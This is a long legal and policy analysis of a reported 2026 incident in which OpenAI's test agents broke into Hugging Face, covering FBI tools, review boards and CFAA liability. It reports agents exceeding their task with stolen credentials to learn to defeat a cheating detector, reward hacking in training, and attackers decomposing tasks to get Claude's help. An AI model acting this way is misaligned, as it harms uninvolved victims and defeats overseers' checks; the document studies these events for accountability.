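A preservation request is the quickest of these tools, and it may be the most urgent for an AI developer because companies routinely replace experimental models and wipe test machines. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general made a similar demand in August, telling OpenAI to keep all its records of the breach, including notes the agent had left for itself. The federal preservation statute applies to companies that provide communication or computing services, and it is less clear whether it covers a developer's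 private test records. But destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, so a letter from a prosecutor should have much the same effect.

Investigators would want the company to save the exact model as well as the logs. With the model, the harness and the original instructions, an expert could rerun the test and see whether agents attacked again. Because a model's output normally involves some randomness, the rerun would not reproduce the intrusion step by step, and the original transcripts would remain the best evidence of what happened.

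A grand jury subpoena would be the main tool against a developer that ran its own agent. A prosecutor can issue one without showing probable cause, and a company that objects has to persuade a judge that the demand is unreasonable. The company also can't withhold documents because they might incriminate it. Individual employees can still refuse to testify against themselves, and confidential communications with lawyers are generally protected. The protection for communications with lawyers could matter a lot if the company's lawyers directed its internal investigation.

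The agent logs and the list of model versions would identify the model behind each command. An agent's written reasoning might include the conclusion that a server belonged to a stranger, but it would not show that anyone at OpenAI knew this unless someone read the reasoning at the time. Staff messages, such as the June 27 advice to let an earlier run continue, are probably the most important records for a criminal case, because guilt under the CFAA depends on what people knew and intended.

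A search warrant lets agents take the evidence themselves instead of relying on the company to find it. But a judge must first find probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. If nobody intended the break-in, the company could argue that there was no crime. Prosecutors can usually avoid that dispute if the company complies with subpoenas.

When a customer ran the agent, the developer is usually only a witness. A subpoena to the developer could identify the account holder within days, but the name may not lead to the attacker. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes an Amazon study that found Chinese-linked groups stealing credentials for AI models on a large scale and using them to hunt for more credentials. A stolen account would lead the FBI to another victim. If the attacker used a Chinese developer's service,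 the records are probably in China, where a US subpoena has little practical force.

### Disruption and charges

The FBI prioritizes arrests, prosecutions and extraditions where possible. Many suspects live in countries that won't hand them over, so the bureau also counts seizing hackers' money or disabling their servers and tools as a success. In January 2025, for example, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used court orders to delete PlugX, a spying program used by Chinese state-backed hackers, from about 4,200 US computers.

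An ordinary case can still end with a person in court. Prosecutors have charged Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian, with helping Russian-backed groups carry out dozens of attacks on important US systems. She pleaded not guilty after her extradition, according to Fox News' *Chinese-sponsored hackers conducted cyberattack using AI*.

If the intruder is a model that escaped during a test, the developer can stop the test, as OpenAI did in July. If the developer refused, prosecutors would need a court order, and it is unclear which kind would suit a domestic company that denied committing any crime.

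Prosecutors also have more options with a company than with a hacker abroad. They can charge the company, quietly close the case, or agree to drop or withhold charges if the company pays a penalty and improves its controls. Under Justice Department policy, they are supposed to consider whether the company came forward, cooperated and fixed the problem, and these factors would probably help OpenAI.

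### The warnings about Artex and similar tools

On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned organisations about Artex. The bureau's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates its malicious use back to at least August and lists targets in ten industries, including finance, energy and healthcare. In one campaign, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

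People still choose the targets in these attacks. The FBI says Artex needs "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting", but a person has to set that objective. Investigators therefore still have a human suspect, even if that person typed no attack commands and knows little about hacking.

Artex has no model of its own. It can connect to American models such as Claude and GPT, but the FBI reports that Chinese models are the most common on the attackers' systems that analysts examined. DeepSeek's Flash models are the most used, partly because they are cheap and show no visible safeguards when a user describes the work as security testing. This makes investigations harder, because investigators could get records much more easily from Anthropic or OpenAI.

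The developer, whom Greig names as the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua, denied responsibility for crimes committed with Artex and took down its code on October 8. This did little to stop the tool, since copies and a commercial version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a later count of 8,427, nearly all first seen after the takedown. Security researchers run some of these panels, so neither figure is a count of attackers.

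The warning is less reliable on some details. The FBI wrote that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a company that sells software for managing other firms' computers, had given intruders access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. A version of the same text in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins to those accounts, which is the safer claim. The FBI also dates Artex's release to July, while Greig gives August.

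On December 5, the FBI widened the warning to AI attack frameworks in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes Artex as one example of a broader shift and adds law enforcement to the list of targets. Drawing on victims' reports and its own investigations, the bureau lists signs that an agent may be at work: very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found credentials. Artex may also leave its name in files or in the label it sends to identify itself to websites.

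These signs can help a victim recognise an agent, but they are weak evidence of who ran it. An attacker can change a label in seconds. The notice lists about 100 network addresses, but the FBI cautions that cloud companies may have since reassigned some of them to harmless customers. The behavioural signs would also fit OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face quite well, so a victim could not use them to tell a criminal's tool from an agent that had escaped from a test.

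The two documents also do not show how common such attacks are, because the bureau did not publish a count of incidents. Otto reports that recent breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance exams, have been linked to Artex. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft has also linked Chinese and North Korean state-backed groups to the tool. An arrest is unlikely in such cases, even if the FBI identifies the people responsible.

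### The six steps of Countershift

Countershift is a defensive campaign that the FBI launched on November 30, 2026 and plans to run until March 1, 2027. All its field offices are taking part, and any organisation can join, from a large bank to a county government. CISA, which issued its own alert on attack tools the same day, and the NSA are contributing expertise. Caputo (2026), in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*, lists the campaign's six steps:

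1. "Defend at machine speed": stop automated break-ins before they spread.
2. "Secure machine identities": protect the passwords and access keys that programs use, and know how to shut off a stolen one.
3. "Secure the software you trust": check updates for malicious code, and be ready to remove a bad one.
4. "Secure and harness" AI: put security controls on AI systems so that they don't become a way in.
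5. "Verify who gets access": catch impostors who pose as job applicants, employees or suppliers.
6. "Operate through disruption": prepare ways to keep essential services running during an attack.

Caputo describes the first step as using AI against fast break-ins. Constantin describes it as mostly deciding in advance who may act and what may run automatically. Constantin's description is closer to the FBI's own instructions in *Countershift 01*, and a small organisation could follow it without buying anything.

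The second step might have limited the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents relied heavily on exposed credentials. But Countershift is aimed at potential victims. It doesn't include steps for AI developers to keep their tests contained or to call the FBI when a test escapes.

The campaign is also meant to bring victims to the FBI sooner. Most businesses deal with their local office only after an attack, Caputo notes. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes Kash Patel, the FBI's director, as saying the bureau wants to "streamline reporting". Harry Thomas, a founder of the security company Frenos, told Zurier that the government was late. Thomas said that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, the fourth should hear about it in time to act. That is a fair test of the campaign, though it depends on the first three companies reporting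 their attacks. John Strand, who owns a security firm, was more positive and compared the government's role to a weather station. He also pointed out that organisations may have to answer for what they did after a warning, which might make some less keen to receive one.

### The 2025 Claude espionage case

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it. The attackers got Claude to help by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a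 security firm testing its clients' defences.

Despite the automation, this was a fairly conventional case for the FBI, because it involved human attackers who had a motive and had hidden their purpose from the company whose model they used. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Agents could have asked Anthropic for payment details, login addresses and, with a warrant, the attackers' instructions to Claude. Those instructions would be unusually good evidence, since hackers rarely write out in plain language what they want to steal. The hard part was reaching suspects who were probably in China, and no US charges over the campaign appear to be public.

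In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim went to law enforcement before anyone knew whose model was responsible. The model turned out to belong to a US company, which admitted its role and helped Hugging Face investigate. The FBI could reach everyone involved, but it was no longer clear that anyone had committed a crime.

### What is public about a federal inquiry into OpenAI

The FBI almost certainly knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after the FBI had been told, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). This account fits the dates in OpenAI's later report. It also suggests that the FBI was among the agencies Hugging Face had contacted but didn't name.

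The public record of the FBI's response ends soon afterwards. The bureau declined to comment on July 23, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, OpenAI later said it would give its technical report to the relevant government authorities, but it did not specify which ones. The FBI's November and December warnings are about attackers' tools and give no information about the case.

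This silence is weak evidence for or against an investigation. The Justice Department normally neither confirms nor denies an investigation, and the law forbids prosecutors and agents to reveal what happens before a grand jury. A decision not to charge often stays private. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring hacking charges, so they could wait until the summer of 2031. OpenAI is free to disclose any subpoena it receives, and it might have to disclose a serious federal case to investors if it sells shares to the public.

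Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened the known federal inquiry in September (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour. Senators can demand documents and embarrass a company, but they cannot prosecute it.

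State officials have been more visible. California sued OpenAI in November, and Delaware's Department of Justice served the company with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

### Why the case is awkward for investigators

The FBI has no obvious suspect to arrest, because it cannot charge a model and the employees who started the test were doing their jobs. In its September strategy, published two months after the intrusion, the FBI describes the main threats as state-backed hackers and criminals who work for profit, and OpenAI is neither.

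OpenAI also holds most of the evidence about its own conduct. Forlini noted that by late July, Hugging Face had published a detailed reconstruction while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points. OpenAI's August report was much more detailed, but the company still chose what to include. Investigators would need the underlying records and someone outside the company to check that they were complete.

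Hugging Face ran into this problem when its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' full activity records and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). A victim that doesn't want to sue can only ask, but a grand jury could have demanded the records. It would have kept them secret, though, and Delangue wanted OpenAI to publish them.

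Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has also said the company strongly believes OpenAI had "no malicious intent", and he praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. The Record wondered in July whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Doing so would not end a federal case, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. But prosecutors would need Hugging Face's staff as witnesses, and a defence lawyer would certainly quote Delangue to the jury.

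Prosecutors have a reasonable argument for restraint, because OpenAI admitted its role within a day of discovering it and charges might discourage other developers from coming forward. The counterargument is that a company shouldn't escape a criminal inquiry just because it was embarrassed and behaved well afterwards. Schneier asked in August why the government wasn't charging OpenAI under the CFAA. No federal official seems to have answered publicly, and Johnson (2026) found in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may not offer a clear answer.

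## Who investigates the causes after an incident

No federal agency has the job of finding out why an AI-run intrusion happened and publishing the answer. CISA helps a victim repair its systems, and its work can end when the intruder is out and the weakness is fixed. Prosecutors can stop once they know whether they can prove a crime. An inquiry into causes has to go further because it is meant to prevent later incidents, often at companies uninvolved in the first.

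In the Hugging Face case, for example, repair meant fixing the dataset service and replacing stolen credentials. A prosecutor would want to know who at OpenAI knew the agents were reaching the internet. Neither the repairs nor a prosecution would necessarily explain why agents taking a test attacked an unrelated company.

The test itself partly explains the incident, because agents that couldn't solve a task looked for another way to pass. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board.

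Training probably contributed too. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to high scores. Other developers could easily be making the same mistakes.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The federal government used to have a board that investigated the causes of major cyber incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Joe Biden created it by executive order in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security ran it. Its members came from agencies such as the FBI and the NSA and from private companies. It could review incidents classed as "significant" under PPD-41, interview people, ask for documents and publish recommendations.

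The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews. The first covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, and the second covered the hacking group Lapsus$. The third, published in April 2024, covered Chinese hackers who had read US officials' email by forging access tokens for Microsoft's email service.

The Microsoft review is the best argument for having such a board. Microsoft had said publicly that the hackers probably took a crucial key from a file saved after a system crash, but it had never found a crash file containing the key. It corrected the statement in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

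The board had no subpoena power, so Microsoft's cooperation was voluntary. A company that sold less to the government might have refused. In 2023, the department asked Congress to write the board into law and let it issue subpoenas, but Congress did not do so.

The board had other weaknesses. Its members had full-time jobs elsewhere, and its deputy chair worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft. It also never reviewed the SolarWinds intrusion, although Biden's order had made that its first assignment. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs examined the board's record at a January 2024 hearing, published as *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

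In January 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against US telephone companies, and never published a report on it. Trump does not appear to have revoked the part of Biden's order that created the board, so the secretary of homeland security could probably appoint new members without waiting for Congress. There is no public sign that the secretary has done so.

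Even a working board could only have asked OpenAI for its records in July 2026.

### The reviews that OpenAI arranged

Most public knowledge of the causes comes from two documents published on August 26. OpenAI's own report is 37 pages long and the review by METR and Redwood Research is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

CrowdStrike's part is harder to judge because the firm does not appear to have published its own account, so readers must rely on OpenAI's description of what it checked and found. OpenAI says it engaged CrowdStrike to validate key findings and also retained it "to assist counsel". Companies often arrange investigations this way because work done for their lawyers may be confidential in a lawsuit, though that protection isn't certain. In 2020, a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security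 firm's report on a breach, partly because the bank would have needed such a report anyway.

Wijk and colleagues, who carried out the METR and Redwood review, disclosed much more about their terms. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then twice more when they needed better data, and they spent six days on its premises in total. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

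#### Who set the scope

OpenAI chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13. It runs from the day agents first gained administrator rights on the Artifactory server to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. This is too narrow for an inquiry into the attack's causes, though it is sensible for a history of the attack.

On May 13, an agent in a training run used someone's exposed Hugging Face token to search the site for a missing file. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the July intrusion to the tokens that other agents used on May 26, but it also reports that the agents behind the July message board had been trained while an earlier board and a route to the internet were available. They may have learned the behaviour then. The outside reviewers could not test this because their scope excluded the May events and how the behaviour arose in training.

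The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six of the questions were close to ones METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the incident. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The reviewers therefore did not assess the June 27 advice to let a run continue, which any inquiry into causes should examine.

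#### What the reviewers found

Agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to defeat this check, which, as far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI had never switched on.

The instructions told each agent to use one particular weakness and warned that other methods would fail, so they were not the obvious cause. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. They joined in partly because they thought the cheating research would be useful and partly from a general tendency to help other agents. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly took part.

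A few agents organised much of the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. About 95% of the agents involved used the unreleased research model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol.

The ExploitGym creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, while OpenAI counts 22% of tasks as unsolved. Both figures could be correct, since an agent might get the right answer through a different weakness or by cheating.

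#### How independent it was

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version, and cut some details of how the research model was trained. The reviewers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* includes unflattering findings and contradicts OpenAI on why the agents attacked. But the reviewers had an incentive to avoid upsetting OpenAI, which could refuse to invite them next time. They admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong was right about the incentives but went a bit too far in arguing that no other industry would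 call such a report independent.

The 1,300 or so transcripts were also far too long for the three reviewers to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The reviewers noticed no lies in the agents' analysis, but were not confident they would have caught one.

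The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents defying their users, escaping tests or faking results. For future investigations, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. In the Hugging Face case, its reviewers could do neither with the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

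### Two proposed boards

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Johnson reports that the president would appoint its five members for five-year terms, with Senate approval, and that no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would also examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight, but it could not assign legal fault.

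The design closely follows the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. The NTSB has the same number of members, the same terms and the same limit on party membership.

| | Cyber Safety Review Board | METR and Redwood review | Markey's board | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Part-time members from government and industry | Three researchers | Five members and technical staff | Five members and technical staff |
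| Who decides what to examine | The board and the homeland security secretary | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | The board, within the limits of the bill | The board, within the limits of the law |
| Subpoena power | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Near misses | No specific duty | Not in scope | Yes | Some |

The NTSB also has advantages that subpoenas alone would not give Markey's board. Airlines must tell it about an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage, and large aircraft must carry flight recorders. AI developers have no comparable federal duty to report an intrusion or keep transcripts. If the board learned of an incident from the news two months later, the company might already have routinely deleted the relevant records.

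Markey's board would also differ from the NTSB in its independence. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could criticise the department freely. Markey's board would coordinate with the secretary of commerce, whose department promotes American industry and contains CAISI. This wouldn't necessarily compromise the board, but it is a strange choice if an investigation might have to criticise CAISI's guidance.

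The bill also applies only to intrusions that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face would probably qualify as part of the information technology sector, though OpenAI could dispute that. The bill probably would not cover the intrusion into the Australian health portal, even though an American company's model carried it out.

The second proposal is a bipartisan bill. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on it in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on November 18, after a series of technology outages. Outages often involve no intruder. In July 2024, for instance, a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. A board that covered such failures as well as AI-run intrusions would have more work than Markey's, and it might have to investigate CrowdStrike, the security firm that helped OpenAI.

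The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Objections to a new board

One objection is that a board would expose secrets. Its investigators would see how a company trains its models, and perhaps attack methods that still work. OpenAI's cuts to the METR and Redwood review suggest how much developers care about protecting their training methods. The usual reply is that the NTSB already handles aircraft makers' confidential designs, and that federal employees can go to prison for revealing trade secrets. These safeguards protect better against deliberate disclosure than against theft. Hackers have repeatedly broken into federal agencies, and a collection of AI companies' training methods and unpatched flaws would be an attractive target. A board could reduce the danger by examining the most sensitive material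 on the company's premises, as METR and Redwood did.

Companies may also fear that a board's findings will be used against them in lawsuits, which a ban on assigning fault would not by itself prevent. Aviation law goes further and bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions in suits for damages, though lawyers can still use the facts its investigators collect. Without a similar rule, OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to contest every subpoena.

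Others doubt that the government needs another body. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that some members at a December 2 hearing thought existing law might already provide suitable means of enforcement. According to Johnson (2026) in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Neil Chilson of the nonprofit Abundance Institute told the hearing that incidents like Hugging Face's "trace back to human decisions". Chilson wanted the law to hold operators responsible for careless choices. But somebody first has to establish what those choices were, and a prosecutor who decides not to bring charges usually doesn't publish the evidence.

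The new bodies could well duplicate one another's work. A bill published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, though its work concerns testing models before release. A new investigative board would also need a rule for sharing evidence with the FBI. In aviation, the NTSB hands the lead to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds that a crash may have been a deliberate crime.

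The strongest objection is that government investigations are slow. The NTSB typically takes one to two years to finish one, and the Cyber Safety Review Board took almost eight months to finish its Microsoft review. OpenAI, by contrast, published its report five weeks after admitting its role. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, raised a similar concern about rulemaking at the December hearing, asking what use a rule would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then.

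A slow final report can still be useful, because some causes outlast any one model. In two years, developers will probably still give agents impossible tasks, and staff will still have to decide whether an alert is serious enough to stop a test. The NTSB publishes preliminary facts within about a month and can issue urgent recommendations before its investigation ends. An AI board would need to do the same, because the developer might train several newer models in the same way before the full report is finished.

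## Whether a company commits a crime when its own model hacks

A company probably doesn't commit a federal hacking crime when a model it is testing breaks into someone else's computers without being told to. The CFAA, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people and companies who break into computers on purpose, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents inside Hugging Face or knew they were there at the time. Even serious carelessness about whether a model might break in is not enough. A company that noticed a break-in and let it continue might be committing a crime. Two senators want careless companies to be criminally liable too.

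### What the CFAA prohibits

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986 and has amended it several times. Most of the argument about how it applies to AI agents is over what a few of its terms mean.

The term "protected computer" covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means almost anything connected to the internet. A computer abroad also counts if its use affects American commerce or communications. Prosecutors could therefore argue that the Australian health portal qualifies, though that argument is harder to make for a site that publishes statistics on Australian drug subsidies.

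The statute doesn't define access "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared the question to a gate that is either open or closed to a particular person. A person "exceeds authorized access" by entering a computer lawfully and then taking information from a part of it that is closed to them. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) cites a 2022 appeals court ruling that reading public web pages, without getting around a login or similar barrier, does not typically count as unauthorised access. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that OpenAI's agents committed no hacking offence by reading public pages on the Securities and Exchange Commission's websites. Using a leaked password is different, because the account's owner has closed the gate to strangers, even if anyone can find the password.

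"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Deleting or altering a file clearly qualifies, but courts have disagreed about whether copying one does. "Loss" means a victim's reasonable costs, such as investigating the intrusion and restoring systems, plus revenue lost while a service was down.

Four offences are most relevant to an AI-run intrusion. GovInfo, the federal government's document service, has the official text of the damage offences. CustomsMobile, a private site that republishes federal law, had the same wording in November 2026.

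| Offence | Required conduct and mental state | Required result | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2)(C) | Intentional access, without authorisation or beyond it | The intruder obtains information from a protected computer | One year, or five in more serious cases, such as hacking for profit |
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program or command | Damage that the sender intended | Ten years if the loss reaches $5,000 or another listed harm occurs |
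| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage that the intruder caused recklessly | Five years, on the same condition |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage and loss, even if the intruder could not have expected them | One year |

Recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, appears only in 1030(a)(5)(B), where it applies to the damage and not to the entry. Under the Ninth Circuit's *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, jurors must find that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation before they consider whether the defendant recklessly impaired something on it.

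Suppose a man breaks into a hospital's network to read a celebrity's medical file and crashes a server. If he knew his methods might crash it and went ahead anyway, he is guilty of reckless damage. Now suppose a company knows that its model might get into the hospital's network, tests it anyway, and the model crashes the same server. The company may have been just as reckless, but it is not guilty of this offence because it did not intentionally enter the network.

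This results from a deliberate choice by Congress as well as the statute's age. In 1986 Congress raised the mental state required for obtaining information from "knowingly" to "intentionally". The Senate committee explained that it wanted to punish deliberate trespass, not mistaken, inadvertent or careless entry. It was thinking of people who opened the wrong file by accident, not of companies running hundreds of agents.

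Justice Department policy is similar. The Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors, tells them to be ready to prove that the accused knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. This requirement is a policy that the department could change without Congress, although Johnson, who quotes the manual, attributes it to the law itself. Changing the policy would probably not help prosecutors much, because they would still have to persuade a jury that the access was intentional.

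### Whose mental state counts

The CFAA applies to companies because it defines "person" to include firms and corporations. A company has no mind, so courts look at what its employees knew and intended. Since a 1909 Supreme Court case about illegal railway rebates, federal courts have held a company guilty of an employee's crime if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

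Under this rule, a company can be guilty even if the employee was junior and the company had forbidden the conduct. In 1972, the Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction for an illegal boycott of suppliers, although the purchasing agent had disobeyed instructions. If an OpenAI engineer had told agents to steal test answers from Hugging Face, OpenAI could be guilty even if its staff handbook banned hacking.

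A model cannot take the engineer's place under this rule. The word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is a person or organisation that has agreed to act for someone else and can have legal duties of its own. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A prosecutor could argue that the words "or other entity" at the end of the CFAA's definition of a person cover a model, but a court would almost certainly disagree. A conviction would also achieve little, since a model can't pay a fine or go to prison.

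Federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if that person had performed it. If a court regards the model as an instrument, it could therefore treat the agents' commands as OpenAI's own conduct. But an instrument has no intent that the court could attribute to its user, so the prosecutor still has to prove that someone at the company had a guilty mind, or persuade the court to accept one of two substitutes.

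Wilful blindness is one substitute for knowledge. In a 2011 patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that a person counts as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The usual example is a courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and takes care never to open it. The court added that recklessness and negligence are not enough. Wilful blindness replaces only knowledge, so a prosecutor would still have to argue that the access was intentional.

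The other substitute, collective knowledge, is more controversial. Suppose one employee knows that a test machine is connected to the internet, and another knows that the model on it attacks whatever it can reach, but neither knows that the company is endangering strangers. In a 1987 case about a bank's failure to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court in Boston let the jury combine what different employees knew. Other courts have been sceptical, and in 2010 an appeals court in Washington rejected a similar approach in a civil fraud case.

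Combining what different people know is also easier to defend than combining what they intend. If two people each know half of a fact, they can loosely be said to know all of it together, but their separate innocent intentions do not add up to an intent to commit a crime. A federal judge in San Francisco went some way towards accepting collective intent in the prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric over a deadly 2010 pipeline explosion. But that company had a legal duty to inspect and maintain its pipes, whereas the CFAA imposes no comparable duty on AI developers to contain their models.

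### The elements applied to Hugging Face

Most of the elements are easy to establish in the Hugging Face case. The company's servers are protected computers because people all over the world use them. The agents got in with other people's credentials and then ran their own commands on machines that Hugging Face had closed to outsiders. OpenAI was a customer, but a customer account gives no right to read a company's internal secrets. The agents copied private source code and reached five customer datasets, so they obtained information. If a person had done this deliberately, prosecutors would have a case under section 1030(a)(2)(C).

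They could probably prove damage as well. An agent changed a private code repository, which impaired its integrity at least temporarily, and the commands that agents ran on 41 servers may have left other changes. OpenAI's lawyers would answer that nobody released the altered code and that the agents made their destructive cloud requests in a simulation mode. Loss is easier to prove, because Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace credentials, and at the rates security specialists charge, the cost must have passed $5,000 quickly.

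The case fails when prosecutors have to identify who intended the access. By early July, several OpenAI employees knew that agents had reached the internet or taken over an internal server, and the company still resumed testing on July 7 after repairs. But according to the public record, nobody at the company connected its agents with Hugging Face until July 20, a week after the agents' last recorded action there.

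Senator Josh Hawley called the test itself reckless in a letter to OpenAI, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He may well be right, but the CFAA does not punish recklessness about entering a computer. The best evidence for his view is the June 27 advice to let a run continue, because staff already knew that agents were using an internal server in ways nobody had approved.

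A prosecutor might try 1030(a)(5)(A) instead, because it does not require unauthorised access. OpenAI's staff knowingly started software that transmitted commands, which might satisfy the transmission element. But the offence also requires intent to cause damage, and there is no sign that any employee intended to damage Hugging Face. A prosecutor can't replace that requirement with the recklessness standard in 1030(a)(5)(B), which is a separate offence.

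Neither substitute for a guilty individual helps much on the known facts. Wilful blindness fits poorly because, after the July 4 outage, OpenAI's responders investigated, took the server offline and saved its storage, which people avoiding the truth would be unlikely to do. Collective knowledge fits better, since different teams held different pieces of the evidence, but even together those pieces do not seem to have included the break-in at Hugging Face.

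Agents used six exposed Hugging Face tokens on May 26, and an OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access around that time. If someone on that team also saw the tokens and understood that they belonged to strangers, at least one employee knew that OpenAI's agents were using other people's credentials on Hugging Face. This would still not prove intent in July, but prosecutors would want to ask about it. They would also want the staff messages from July 8 to 13. A message showing that an engineer saw the agents inside Hugging Face and chose to let them finish would be strong evidence of intent.

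Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, agrees that the statute does not fit. He told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for these hacks under current law. His opinion deserves some weight because he worked in the office that advises prosecutors on such charges, but he is a former official and did not have access to OpenAI's internal messages.

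Bailey also helped develop the department's policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. The policy would be a poor fit as a defence for OpenAI, because it protects people who set out to test a system for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. OpenAI was testing its own models, nobody had decided to test Hugging Face's security, and the agents were not trying to make the site safer.

### Replacing "AI agent" with "employee"

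Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, offered senators a comparison that makes this result look absurd. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on the summer's events at OpenAI, the report "would read like a criminal indictment", complete with a confession.

This accurately describes the agents' behaviour. They used stolen credentials, copied private code and coordinated their work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Outside reviewers found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task. If a human hacker had written that down, it would have been the prosecutors' best evidence.

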